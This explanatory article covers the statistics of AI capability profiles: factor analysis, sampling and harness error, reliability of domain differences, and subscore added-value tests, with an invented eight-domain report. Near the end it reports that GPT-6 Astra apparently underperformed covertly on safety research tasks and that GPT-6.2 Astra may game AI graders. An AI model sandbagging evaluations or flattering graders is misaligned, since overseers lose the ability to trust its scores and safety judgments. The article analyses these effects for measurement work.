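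The five models that score highest on this component are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that score lowest are all from OpenAI. The component could reflect an ability that varies between models, or just one company's priorities. Epoch AI leans toward the second explanation and calls the component "Claudiness". Factor analysis can't distinguish between these explanations here, because each company's models share both a training approach and a pattern of scores.

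*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces Epoch AI's single scale with four skill axes. One reason it gives is that some tasks are trivial for people but hard for AI models. A single scale might describe the differences between models well and still be a bad way to compare models with people.

Creativity seems to be a clearer case of one ability, at least in text. *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) tested 83 models in six areas, including humor, storytelling and scientific ideas, and found that a single factor explained 81.5% of the variance. On five tasks that people also took, creativity was more general in the models than in the people. One exception was Kimi K2.5, which ranked first in problem solving but wasn't in the top five in any other area.

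None of these studies checked whether tests of biological and cyber risk measure separate abilities. CAISI assumes a single cyber ability in its cyber scale and doesn't test whether it exists. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) comes closest to such a check, with two kinds of hacking task. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked between GLM-5.2 and the leading American models both at exploiting flaws in a browser and at attacking a simulated company network.

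Either a single cyber ability or general ability would produce that order. The size of the gap also depended on the task. In the network attack, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading models. In the browser test, it achieved full control of the target in none of the 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in an average of 20.

### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

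Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, provides a different kind of evidence. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at hacking during training. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. Before releasing the model, the company removed both but kept the general coding tasks.

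Moonshot then measured the effect of the cuts by testing models on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. A model had three attempts per flaw to make the target run code of the attacker's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3.

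An experiment like this can support a claim about a specific ability much better than a profile can. Kimi K3's weak hacking results illustrate the problem with profiles. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that they support an American official's allegation that Moonshot had trained the model on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. That may be true, but a lack of security data or lower general ability could also explain the results. In Moonshot's comparison, the two versions had the same developer, took the same test, and differed mainly in the removed material. If the difference in scores is real, that material is the likely cause.

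However, removing training data could make a model slightly worse at everything, so a lower hacking score doesn't show that the effect was specific to hacking. To rule this out, Moonshot would have to compare the two versions on other tests. Ideally, it would also train a third version without biology material. If removing cyber material lowered only the hacking score, and removing biology material lowered only the biology score, a single general ability couldn't explain both results.

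Maier's account doesn't include any other scores for the uncut version. The released version scored 65.7% on a coding test, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%, so the cuts probably did little damage to its coding.

The fall from 90.5% to 81% could also be partly luck. Both scores match whole numbers of tasks out of 21, as do Kimi K3's 33.3% and the 85.7% that Constantin gives for a rival DeepSeek model. If the test has 21 tasks, the uncut version solved 19 and the released version 17, and two equally capable models could easily differ by that much. A test with two or four times as many tasks would also fit the percentages, and the fall would then be less likely to be luck.

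The much larger difference between Kimi K3 and its successor is evidence for a shared ability. The uncut version's odds of solving a task were about 19 times Kimi K3's, and the released version's were 8.5 times. On a logarithmic scale, the released version still had about three quarters of the improvement. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from other training, probably including the coding tasks that Moonshot kept. The model may also have relied on security material from earlier stages of its training, so the result doesn't show how well it could hack without any such material.

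Beaty and colleagues also used experiments to support their claim that they were measuring creativity and not reasoning. Telling 18 models to "be creative" instead of effective raised their creativity scores by 1.40 standard deviations of the change across models. Turning on extended reasoning in ten other models raised creativity scores by only 0.34. This is useful evidence that the test responds to creativity in particular, though an instruction may change which answers a model gives more than what it can do. The comparison is also inexact because the two groups contained different models.

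### Why a factor across models doesn't describe one model

Factor analysis describes differences between models, so it can't show how abilities depend on one another within a single model. Suppose ten companies with different budgets each split their money equally between biology and hacking, and a model's skill in each area depends only on the money spent on it. The richest company's model will be best at both, and the two scores will correlate perfectly across the ten models. But if one company moved its whole biology budget to hacking, its next model would be better at hacking and useless at biology.

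Epoch AI distinguishes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so any improvement helps with everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are independent, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

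Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes joint training across "hundreds of downstream domains" and "consistent gains in every domain". Those gains could have come from an improvement in one general ability or from separate practice in each domain. Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the second explanation, because Anthropic's work on agentic coding didn't produce exceptional results in advanced mathematics.

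Factor analysis can also produce a factor that doesn't reflect a separate ability. If some companies train their models to refuse biology questions and others don't, biology scores will vary separately from other scores, and the analysis may find a "biology factor" even if the models that refuse know as much biology as the others.

The general factor therefore helps predict a typical new model's score on a hacking test from its scores on other tests. The prediction may fail for a model whose developer deliberately added or removed hacking material, because the correlations come mostly from models whose developers were trying to improve everything at once.

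## How much unevenness in AI scores comes from the measurement

A model that scores 60% on a biology test and 80% on a hacking test isn't necessarily better at hacking than at biology. The hacking test may be easier, a different sample of questions might have closed the gap, or the testers may have given the model better tools for one test. These tests have no norms like Wechsler's, so someone has to put the two scores on a common scale before anyone can tell whether they are uneven.

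### Putting two tests on one scale

Humanity's Last Exam shows how far the questions alone can shape a profile. Sharma and colleagues used an item response model like CAISI's, but estimated each question's discrimination as well as its difficulty. Discrimination measures how sharply the chance of success rises with ability:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

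The median computer science question had a difficulty of about 0.10 and the median engineering question 1.65. The median discriminations were 2.63 and 0.77. Suppose three models each have a single ability, which they use equally in both subjects. The formula gives these chances of success on a question with the median values:

| Model's ability | Computer science question | Engineering question |
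|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5% | 12% |
| 0 | 43% | 22% |
| 1 | 91% | 38% |

The weakest model looks slightly better at engineering and the strongest looks far better at computer science, although neither has any real strength or weakness. The table shows larger differences than the whole exam does, because each subject on the exam mixes easy and hard questions. Average accuracy ranged only from 13% in engineering to 19% in the humanities. The estimates shifted when the researchers refitted them from different starting points, though the hardest and easiest subjects stayed the same.

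One way to link two tests is to give both to people. If a model's 60% in biology beats most professional biologists but its 80% in hacking is below most security professionals, the model is stronger in biology by that standard. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, uses human results this way. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. But professional biologists may be further above the general public in biology than security professionals are in hacking, so comparing a model with experts could give a different profile than comparing it with the public.

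Other AI models can also serve as the reference group. Suppose the reference models average 45% in biology with a standard deviation of 10, and 85% in hacking with a standard deviation of 5. A model that scores 60% in biology and 80% in hacking is then 1.5 standard deviations above average in biology and 1 below in hacking. This profile can change whenever someone adds a model to the group. It also can't show that AI models in general are better at one domain than the other, because the average model has a flat profile by definition.

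A tester could instead match the tasks, for instance by how long each takes a skilled person. Item response theory can't match them by itself, because if the tests share no questions, the software usually sets the average ability on each to zero. That again assumes that the models are, on average, equally good at both.

### Sampling error across eight domains

Even on a perfect common scale, a model with no strengths or weaknesses would get uneven scores. Suppose a model takes tests in eight domains with 100 questions each, and its true accuracy in every domain is two thirds. The standard error of one domain score is

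√(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) ÷ number of questions) = √(0.667 × 0.333 ÷ 100) = 0.047

or 4.7 percentage points. With eight independent scores, the highest and lowest are on average 2.85 standard errors apart, which is about 13 points. A typical profile for this model might have a "peak" of 73% and a "dip" of 60%.

The 95% margin for comparing two domains chosen in advance is also about 13 points. A reader who compares every pair would therefore find at least one "significant" difference in about half of such flat profiles. One profile in twenty would have a gap of more than 20 points. If one domain has only 25 questions, its standard error doubles to 9.4 points, which makes it the most likely place for a false peak or dip.

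The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how uneven a model really is. *Beyond statistical significance* (2025) separates the variation in a model's scores across languages from the variation that would appear if someone repeated each test, and the same method works for domains. If a model's eight domain scores have a standard deviation of 6 points, their variance is 36. Sampling error of 4.7 points accounts for about 22 of that, or roughly 60%. The remaining 14 implies that the model's true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 3.7 points. This estimate is imprecise with only eight domains, but it describes the model better than the raw profile does.

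### The reliability of a difference between domains

Psychologists use a formula for the reliability of a difference between two subtests, and it also applies to a group of AI models. Suppose many models take two of these 100-question tests in different domains, their observed scores in each domain have a standard deviation of 15 points, and their true scores in the two domains correlate at 0.95.

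The observed variance is 15² = 225 and the error variance is 22, so each domain score has a reliability of 0.90. Error lowers the correlation between the observed scores to 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.86. With unrounded values, the formula gives a reliability of 0.31 for the difference. The real differences have a standard deviation of 4.5 points, while error adds differences with a standard deviation of 6.7 points. If one model's gap is 15 points wider than the average model's, the best estimate is that about 5 of those points are real.

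The next table keeps the real variation between models the same and changes the number of questions. Its last column uses a lower correlation between the true scores.

| Questions per domain | Reliability of each score | Reliability of the difference, true correlation 0.95 | Reliability of the difference, true correlation 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| 250 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
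| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

Longer tests help much more with AI models than in an IQ battery, because a model can answer 1,000 questions without getting tired. A correlation of 0.95 is also a high value to assume. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. Measurement error lowers that figure, but the spread of release dates raises it.

The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent, that errors in the two domains are unrelated, and that each model's error is about what it would be at two-thirds accuracy. It treats every model as if it had drawn its own questions. When all the models answer the same questions, an unusually hard set lowers all their scores, and this effect partly cancels out when the models are compared. If half of the error variance canceled in this way, the 0.31 would rise to 0.48. Most other departures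 from these assumptions would lower the figure.

### Running the same test again

An AI model can give different answers to the same question, so its score changes from run to run. This matters most for agents, systems in which a model works through a task in many steps with software tools. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran agents built on three fairly small or mid-sized models ten times each on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of ten identical runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, depending on the configuration.

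Setting the models' temperature to zero, which should make them always choose the most likely next word, didn't remove the variation. Rounding in the hardware and the way servers group requests can still change a word, and one early change can lead the agent to take different steps from then on. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of the text. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt and 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times.

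That agent's scores had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points across the ten runs. The sampling formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points for a test of 500 tasks, so run-to-run variation accounts for about half of the error variance. Averaging many runs would remove that half, but the rest comes from which 500 tasks are in the test, and only adding tasks can reduce it.

Reruns can vary more on other tests. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) reports ten evaluations of one unchanged setup on ARC-AGI-3, with scores from 43.4 to 55.4 and a standard deviation of 4.0. Pairs of runs differed by 4.7 points on average, so someone who ran one evaluation in each of two domains could easily mistake a difference of that size for a small strength.

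### Prompts, tools and memory

The software around a model, usually called a scaffold or harness, controls what information the model receives, which tools it can use and what carries over between steps. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the programming test SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's Claude Code. On SWE-bench Verified, the choice of scaffold changed scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

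ARC-AGI-3 is a more extreme case. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapted setup and 70.3% with the standard one. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
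|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning effort | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Fable's 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's list of results, which doesn't include the setup. The list's scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini match their adapted results, so Fable's is probably an adapted result too. If so, the setup also changes which model comes first.

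The 30-point difference for GPT-6.2 Astra is more than twice the gap that chance would typically produce between the best and worst of eight 100-question domains. A tester who used the standard setup for these games and a well-adapted one for programming could wrongly conclude that the model was weak at exploring unfamiliar environments. Adding more games wouldn't correct the error, because they would all use the same setup.

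The effect of one setting can also depend on another. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum in the standard setup, but was between 98% and 100% at every effort level from medium up in the adapted setup. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that even at a reasoning effort of "none", the adapted setup gave 96.7%, 34 points more than the standard one at maximum effort.

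In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official setup understated what GPT-5.6 Sol could do. The model had scored 7.8% because the setup discarded its reasoning after each action, as The Decoder explains. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. That is a good reason to use the standard setup for comparing models. For a claim about danger, the score from an adapted setup matters more, because an attacker can choose whichever setup works best.

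Claiming that an AI is more capable in one domain than another requires test setups that are equally good in both. This is hard to establish because a tester can't easily rule out a better setup for either domain.

### When more questions stop helping

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how much scaffolds limit what agent tests can measure. They used generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and others developed to split the error in a test score into separate sources. Their main data were about 30,000 attempts by 54 models with 13 scaffolds on nine benchmarks. For a ranking of models on one benchmark, the reliability is

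model variance ÷ (model variance + model-by-task variance ÷ tasks + model-by-scaffold variance ÷ scaffolds + leftover variance ÷ (tasks × scaffolds))

Model variance is how much the models' average scores over all tasks and scaffolds differ. Model-by-scaffold variance is large when a scaffold suits some models better than others. The formula omits any effect that a scaffold has equally on every model, because that effect doesn't change the ranking.

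Adding tasks reduces only the error terms that are divided by the number of tasks. If true differences between models and differences in how the scaffold affects them each have a variance of 1, a test with one scaffold cannot have a reliability above 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.50, however many tasks it has. With four scaffolds, the limit is 1 ÷ (1 + 1/4) = 0.80.

Hardy and colleagues found that the benchmarks ranked complete systems, each a model with a particular scaffold, with reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99, but ranked the models alone with reliabilities of 0.15 to 0.84. An unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the reliabilities for models by at most 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of using websites, the increase would have been from 0.148 to 0.153. Most of the benchmarks had only two scaffolds, so the estimates for individual benchmarks are very uncertain, but the benchmarks clearly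 ranked models less reliably than complete systems.

They also found that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks would raise the reliability of an overall ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. This helps someone who wants one number per model, but not someone who wants a profile, because it improves reliability by averaging out a model's particular strengths on each benchmark as noise. A profile consists of those strengths, so measuring one requires enough tasks and scaffolds in each domain.

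Smaller studies of scaffolds are hard to interpret because their results mix scaffold effects with chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models with four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks. One model's score ranged from 40% to 67% depending on the scaffold, a difference of four tasks. But when the researchers reran one model with the same scaffold, its score rose from 73% to 87%, a difference of two tasks. The same scaffold was the worst for all three models, which is better evidence of a real effect.

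### Other errors that distort a profile

Contamination occurs when a model has seen test questions or their answers beforehand. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 60% in two domains, but a fifth of the questions in one of them have leaked and the model gets all of those right. Its score there will be 68%, and adding more questions from the same source won't remove the extra 8 points. Test software can also leak answers. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* cites a finding that one scaffold supplied with the customer-service test gives models worked examples that overlap with the test.

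Many tests are now too easy to separate the leading models. On the ARC Prize list, ten models share a score of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest test in the series. On ARC-AGI-3, one of those ten scored 35% and another scored 100%. A model near the maximum score on one test can improve a lot with little change in that score, while its scores on harder tests rise. Its profile then becomes more uneven even if the model has improved equally in everything.

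Error bars don't reveal this problem. The standard error on 100 questions is only 1.2 points at 98.5% accuracy, compared with 4.7 at two thirds, so the higher score looks more precise. But a question provides the most information about a model's ability when the model has an even chance of getting it right, and only about a thirteenth as much when the model has a 98% chance.

When questions are related, a test's scores are less precise than its length suggests. Suppose the 100 questions in a domain consist of five questions on each of 20 research papers, and a model's results on questions about the same paper correlate at 0.3. The error variance is then 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2 times what it would be if the questions were independent. The standard error rises from 4.7 to 7.0 points, and the expected gap between the best and worst of eight such domains rises from 13 to 20 points. Adding questions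 on the same 20 papers could never bring the standard error below 5.8 points, so the test needs more papers.

Grading errors can raise or lower a model's score in a whole domain. Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, but testers often use another AI model to grade long answers. If a grader rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 2% of wrong ones, a model with a true accuracy of 70% will score about 64%. It would score 70% on an equally difficult multiple-choice test, apart from lucky guesses.

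A grader's accuracy can depend on the type of task. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, had two people and seven AI models grade 120 essays by students of Chinese. The human graders were more reliable overall, and the AI graders were more consistent on stories than on emails. Combining human and AI scores improved reliability. The comparison with people may be out of date because the AI graders included models as old as ChatGPT-3.5, but the difference between types of writing matters more for a profile.

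Models can also influence their graders. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. If so, its scores would be too high in domains with AI graders and accurate in domains where a program checks the answer.

Finally, a model may score lower than it could, often by accident. Sharma and colleagues couldn't read an answer in 8.2% of responses, mostly because the model returned nothing or the connection failed. Safety filters also blocked some answers. The researchers warn that if missing answers cluster in particular subjects, counting them as wrong could create false differences between subjects.

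Underperformance can also be deliberate. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses evidence that the model held back on safety research without saying so. This is more serious than random error because it could affect the domains that testers worry about. If a model hides its ability in one domain, its profile will have a dip there, and a longer test will only measure the false score more precisely. The level claim that the model is safe in that domain would also be wrong.

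### How testing a model differs from testing a child

A child remembers the questions and gets tired, so psychologists usually have to estimate error from one or two sittings. A tester can run an AI model thousands of times without it remembering earlier runs, and can therefore measure directly how much luck contributes to a score. But when a model is accessed over the internet, the company might change something between runs without announcing it. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* couldn't rule this out for evaluations a month apart, even though every setting its researchers could see was identical.

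The tester can also change one thing at a time. If a model does badly at hacking, the tester can give it better tools, rewrite the prompt or briefly train a copy on similar tasks. A large, quick improvement would suggest that the original score reflected the setup or a lack of effort more than a lack of ability. A psychologist can give a child with a low Digit Span score a different memory test, but can't find out how the same child would have scored with a different education.

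An AI model has no natural population to compare it with, as a child has other children of the same age. The comparison set contains whatever models companies have released and testers have chosen to include. Adding a dozen small models would make a mediocre model look strong.

The choice of models also changes reliability. In the worked example, each domain score had a reliability of 0.90 because the models' scores varied widely. If a tester kept only the leading models and the observed spread fell to 7.5 points, the reliability of each score would drop to about 0.60. The reliability of the difference between domains could stay at 0.31 if the leading models' strengths and weaknesses varied as much as the other models'.

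Norms for AI models would also go out of date quickly. In late July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest ARC-AGI-3 score on ARC Prize's list, at 30%. In early September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% even with the standard setup. A model that was exceptional by July's standards could be well behind the leader six weeks later without having changed. Pearson, by contrast, can use the same norms for children for about a decade.

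## Statistical safeguards for reading a capability profile

A gap between two of an AI model's domain scores can have several causes besides a difference in ability. A tester can check for them in this order:

1. State the claim before testing. Otherwise the tester can pick whichever gap turns out widest and explain it afterward.
2. Put the domains on a common scale, so that an easy test doesn't look like a strength.
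3. Calculate errors that allow for repeated runs, different setups and related questions. Simpler formulas make gaps look more certain than they are.
4. Adjust for the number of comparisons, because with enough of them some gap will look significant by chance.
5. Test whether each domain score has added value. It may just be a noisier version of the total.
6. Shrink the difference, because a wide observed gap is usually wider than the real one.
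7. Repeat the test on fresh questions, in case the gap came from leaked or odd ones.
8. Show that the difference predicts a result outside the test, such as how often experts judge the model's work successful. Even a gap that repeats may reflect only the style of the questions.

### An invented report on eight domains

Suppose a developer has added security material to a model's training and expects the model to be unusually good at hacking. Before testing, the developer writes down a difference claim: compared with 40 reference models, the new model is better at cyber than at biology. For its level claims, it sets a danger threshold of 70% in each domain. The tests then give these results:

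| Domain | Model's score | Reference models' average | Points above reference | Distance from the model's own average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 61% | 55% | 6 | −5 |
| Chemistry | 66% | 58% | 8 | −3 |
| Cyber | 66% | 48% | 18 | +7 |
| AI research | 53% | 42% | 11 | 0 |
| Software | 75% | 62% | 13 | +2 |
| Mathematics | 80% | 66% | 14 | +3 |
| Persuasion | 67% | 60% | 7 | −4 |
| Planning | 56% | 45% | 11 | 0 |

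Compared with the reference models, the model is best at cyber and worst at biology. Its raw scores are highest in mathematics and lowest in AI research, but this is misleading because the reference models also did well in mathematics and badly in AI research. The gap between cyber and biology grows from 5 points to 12 when the reference models' average in each domain is subtracted. Subtracting the averages is enough to put the domains on a common scale because the reference models' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points in every domain.

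### Calculating the error

Each domain has 250 questions. For a model that gets about two thirds right, the usual formula gives a standard error of 3.0 points, which is a variance of 8.9. But the questions come in groups of five about the same paper or program. As in the earlier example of related questions, this multiplies the variance by 2.2, to 19.6. The developer also divided the groups among four setups, and the choice of setup typically moves one domain's score by 3.2 points relative to the others. This adds 3.2² ÷ 4 = 2.6 to the variance. The total variance is 22.1, so the standard error is 4.7 points.

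Repeated runs can make the error look smaller than it is. If the developer asked every question ten times and counted the results as 2,500 separate answers, the usual formula would give a standard error of 0.9 points, even though the test would still contain only 250 different questions.

Miller (2024) recommended standard errors that allow for groups of related questions, and software such as *evalci* (2026) now calculates them. The correction in this example is typical in size. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated tests with related questions and found that the correct standard error was on average 1.4 to 2.1 times the one that treats questions as independent, depending on how closely the questions were related.

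A test of 100 unrelated questions would give a standard error of 4.7 points. If the true scores in different domains correlate at 0.95, the difference between two domains therefore has a reliability of 0.31, as calculated earlier for tests of that length. Using 2,500 questions per domain and 40 setups would cut the standard error to 1.5 points and raise the reliability to 0.82. With the same number of questions but only four setups, the reliability would be 0.69.

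### Adjusting for the number of comparisons

Eight domains form 28 pairs. The simplest adjustment is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. The threshold for each pair becomes 0.05 ÷ 28 ≈ 0.0018, which requires a gap of 3.12 standard errors instead of 1.96. The table shows the gap required under each rule.

| Error used | Standard error of one domain | Margin for one pair chosen in advance | Margin for any of 28 pairs |
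|---|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 3.0 | 8.3 | 13.2 |
| With related questions and setups | 4.7 | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| Larger test | 1.5 | 4.1 | 6.6 |

The 12-point gap between cyber and biology looks significant if the developer uses the usual formula and counts only the pair it chose in advance. With the full error, the gap falls just short of significance. The last column applies to a reader who picked this gap because it was the widest in the table, and there it falls far short. On the larger test, a 12-point gap is significant either way.

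Holm's method is slightly less strict than Bonferroni's and gives the same protection. The tester ranks the pairs from most to least significant, tests the first at 0.05 ÷ 28, the second at 0.05 ÷ 27 and so on, and stops at the first pair that is not significant. Mandujano Reyes applied both methods to six language models that had answered the same 1,497 questions. Of the 15 pairs of models, five differed significantly before correction and three after it.

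Mandujano Reyes also recommends a single overall test before comparing any pairs. For the invented report, the developer would check whether the eight distances in the last column of the first table vary more than error alone would make them. They don't, since their standard deviation of 4.0 points is less than the error of 4.7. About 65% of models with perfectly flat profiles would look at least this uneven. On the larger test, the same distances would be overwhelming evidence of real unevenness.

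*How Are Subscores Reported* describes educational score reports that draw a band around each subscore and tell readers to treat overlapping bands as similar performance. In the invented report, two domains would have to differ by 18.4 points for their 95% bands to separate, compared with 13.0 points for an ordinary test of one pair. The overlap rule is therefore too strict for a pair chosen in advance, but a little too lenient for someone who looks at all 28 pairs.

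### Haberman's test of added value

*When Can Subscores Have Value?* (Haberman, 2008) gives guidelines for deciding whether a subscore is worth reporting. The method compares two estimates of a test-taker's true subscore, one from the observed subscore and one from the total score. If the total score gives the better estimate, the subscore has no added value.

"Better" here means accounting for more of the variation in true subscores. An estimate scores 1 if it is perfect and 0 if it is no better than giving everyone the average. The two scores to compare are:

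accuracy of the subscore = reliability of the subscore

accuracy of the total = (correlation between true subscore and true total)² × reliability of the total

A subscore can fail by containing too much error or by measuring nearly the same thing as the total score, which usually contains less error because it includes more items.

*An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores* (Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman, 2011) applies the test to an exam for future elementary school teachers, with 30 questions in each of four subjects.

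| Subject | Accuracy of the subscore | Accuracy of the total | Added value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.71 | 0.72 | No |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 | Yes |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 | No |
| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 | No |

A total that includes mathematics and reading can measure science better than the science score does. To demonstrate this, the researchers built short forms of the exam with ten science and ten mathematics questions each. Science scores on one form correlated at 0.42 with science scores on another form and at 0.50 with that second form's total.

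Most subscores have no added value. In Sinharay's 2010 survey of 25 tests in use, 16 had no subscore with added value, and only some subscores in the other nine had it. *Calculating the number of marks needed in a subtest* reports added value in only 16 of 94 subtests. Sinharay's simulations suggest that, to have added value, a subscore needs about 20 questions and a correlation with the other subscores below about 0.85 after correcting for measurement error.

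The invented report has plenty of questions, but its domains correlate at 0.95. Each domain score has a reliability of 0.90. The total has a reliability of 0.99 and a squared true correlation of 0.96 with any one domain, so its accuracy as an estimate of that domain is 0.94. Because this is higher than 0.90, none of the eight domain scores has added value, and the model's average over all eight domains is a better guide to how it compares with others at hacking than its hacking score is. On the larger test, every domain score has added value, because its reliability is 0.99 and the total's accuracy is 0.95.

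Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, offer a shortcut:

value-added ratio = 1.15 + 0.51 × reliability of the subscore − 0.67 × its corrected correlation with the rest of the test

A ratio above 1 means the subscore has added value. For the invented domains, the shortcut gives 1.15 + 0.51 × 0.90 − 0.67 × 0.97 = 0.96, the same as dividing 0.90 by 0.94.

*Added Value of Subscores* (2026) points out that Haberman's method ignores the uncertainty in its sample estimates. This is a bigger problem for AI than for school exams, because a school exam may have thousands of test-takers and the developer has only 40 reference models. With 40 models, an estimated correlation of 0.95 between two domains, after correction, has a 95% interval from about 0.82 to 1. The domain scores would have added value if the true correlation were below about 0.90, so a conclusion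 that they have none could easily be wrong. *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing* (Sinharay, 2019) shows how to use significance tests for this decision. The developer could also simulate models with a single ability, as Sharma and colleagues did for Humanity's Last Exam, and count how often a domain appears to have added value by chance.

### Shrinking the difference

Truman Kelley, an American statistician, worked out in the 1920s how to estimate a true score from an observed one:

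estimated true score = group average + reliability × (observed score − group average)

The formula also works for differences. The reference averages have already been subtracted, so the average difference between any two domains is zero among the reference models, and the estimate is the reliability times the observed difference. The 12-point gap shrinks to 0.31 × 12 = 3.8 points, or to 0.82 × 12 = 9.8 points on the larger test.

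These estimates depend on the assumption that the average difference is zero for models like this one. Suppose that models trained on security material are on average 10 points better at cyber than at biology. The estimate for such a model should then move toward 10 instead of zero. With the same reliability, it would be 10 + 0.31 × (12 − 10) = 10.6 points. The developer in the example added security material, so it can't simply assume that the average difference is zero.

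The estimates are also uncertain, with 95% intervals of about −3.5 to 11 points for the original test and 6 to 14 for the larger one. Even on the original test, the model has about an 84% chance of being better at cyber than at biology, relative to the reference models. That is weak evidence of a difference, although the gap was not significant in any test that used the correct error. The larger test barely meets the 0.80 minimum reliability that Watkins and Canivez use for decisions about individuals.

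Shrinking each domain score separately and then subtracting doesn't work. Cyber would fall from 18 points above the reference models to 16.2, and biology from 6 to 5.4, so the gap would only narrow from 12 points to 10.8. Each score shrinks very little because it is quite reliable as a measure of how the model compares with other models, but most of that reliability comes from general ability.

The solution is to use the total score as well. Sinharay and colleagues describe a hypothetical teacher who scored 12 out of 30 in mathematics, where the average was 19.4. Shrinking the mathematics score toward the average, without using the total, gives an estimate of 13.1. The teacher's total was only slightly below average, so the total alone gives an estimate of 18.3. A weighted combination of the two gives about 14.4. In this exam, the combined estimate was more accurate than either estimate alone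 for all four subjects.

For the invented report, the combination puts cyber 13.0 points above the reference models and biology 9.3 points above them. Its accuracy is 0.96, compared with 0.90 for a domain score and 0.94 for the total. A developer could publish these estimates even though the raw domain scores have no added value. But readers might find it strange that a biology score depends partly on how well the model writes software.

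### Fresh questions and outside results

Sinharay and colleagues also used their short forms to check whether strengths and weaknesses repeat. On the first form, 384 people scored 8 out of 10 in mathematics and 4 out of 10 in science. On the second, 68% of them did better in mathematics, about 16% had equal scores, and about 15% did better in science. Another 373 people scored 5 in mathematics and 7 in science on the first form, and only 49% of them did better in science on the second. The mathematics questions were a little easier on average, which made a higher science score less likely to repeat.

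The developer should decide in advance what counts as a successful repeat, since even real gaps tend to shrink on retesting. If the original test were repeated at the same length, the model would have about a 69% chance of doing better at cyber again, but only a 14% chance of showing a gap of 12 points or more. The second gap would have to exceed 13 points to be significant, so a short repeat would probably fail by either standard. A repeat of the larger test would need a gap of only 4.1 points, because there is now just one comparison, and would have about a 98% chance of success.

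The new questions should come from different papers and programs, and preferably from different authors. If the developer only rewords the old questions, any answers that leaked into the training data could produce the same false gap.

For the last step, the developer could give models realistic jobs in both domains, such as securing a company's network or planning a laboratory experiment, and have experts judge the results without seeing the test scores. A model that is relatively better at cyber on the test should also do relatively better on the cyber jobs. One model isn't enough to show this, so the developer would have to compare the difference between the two test scores with the difference in job performance across many models.

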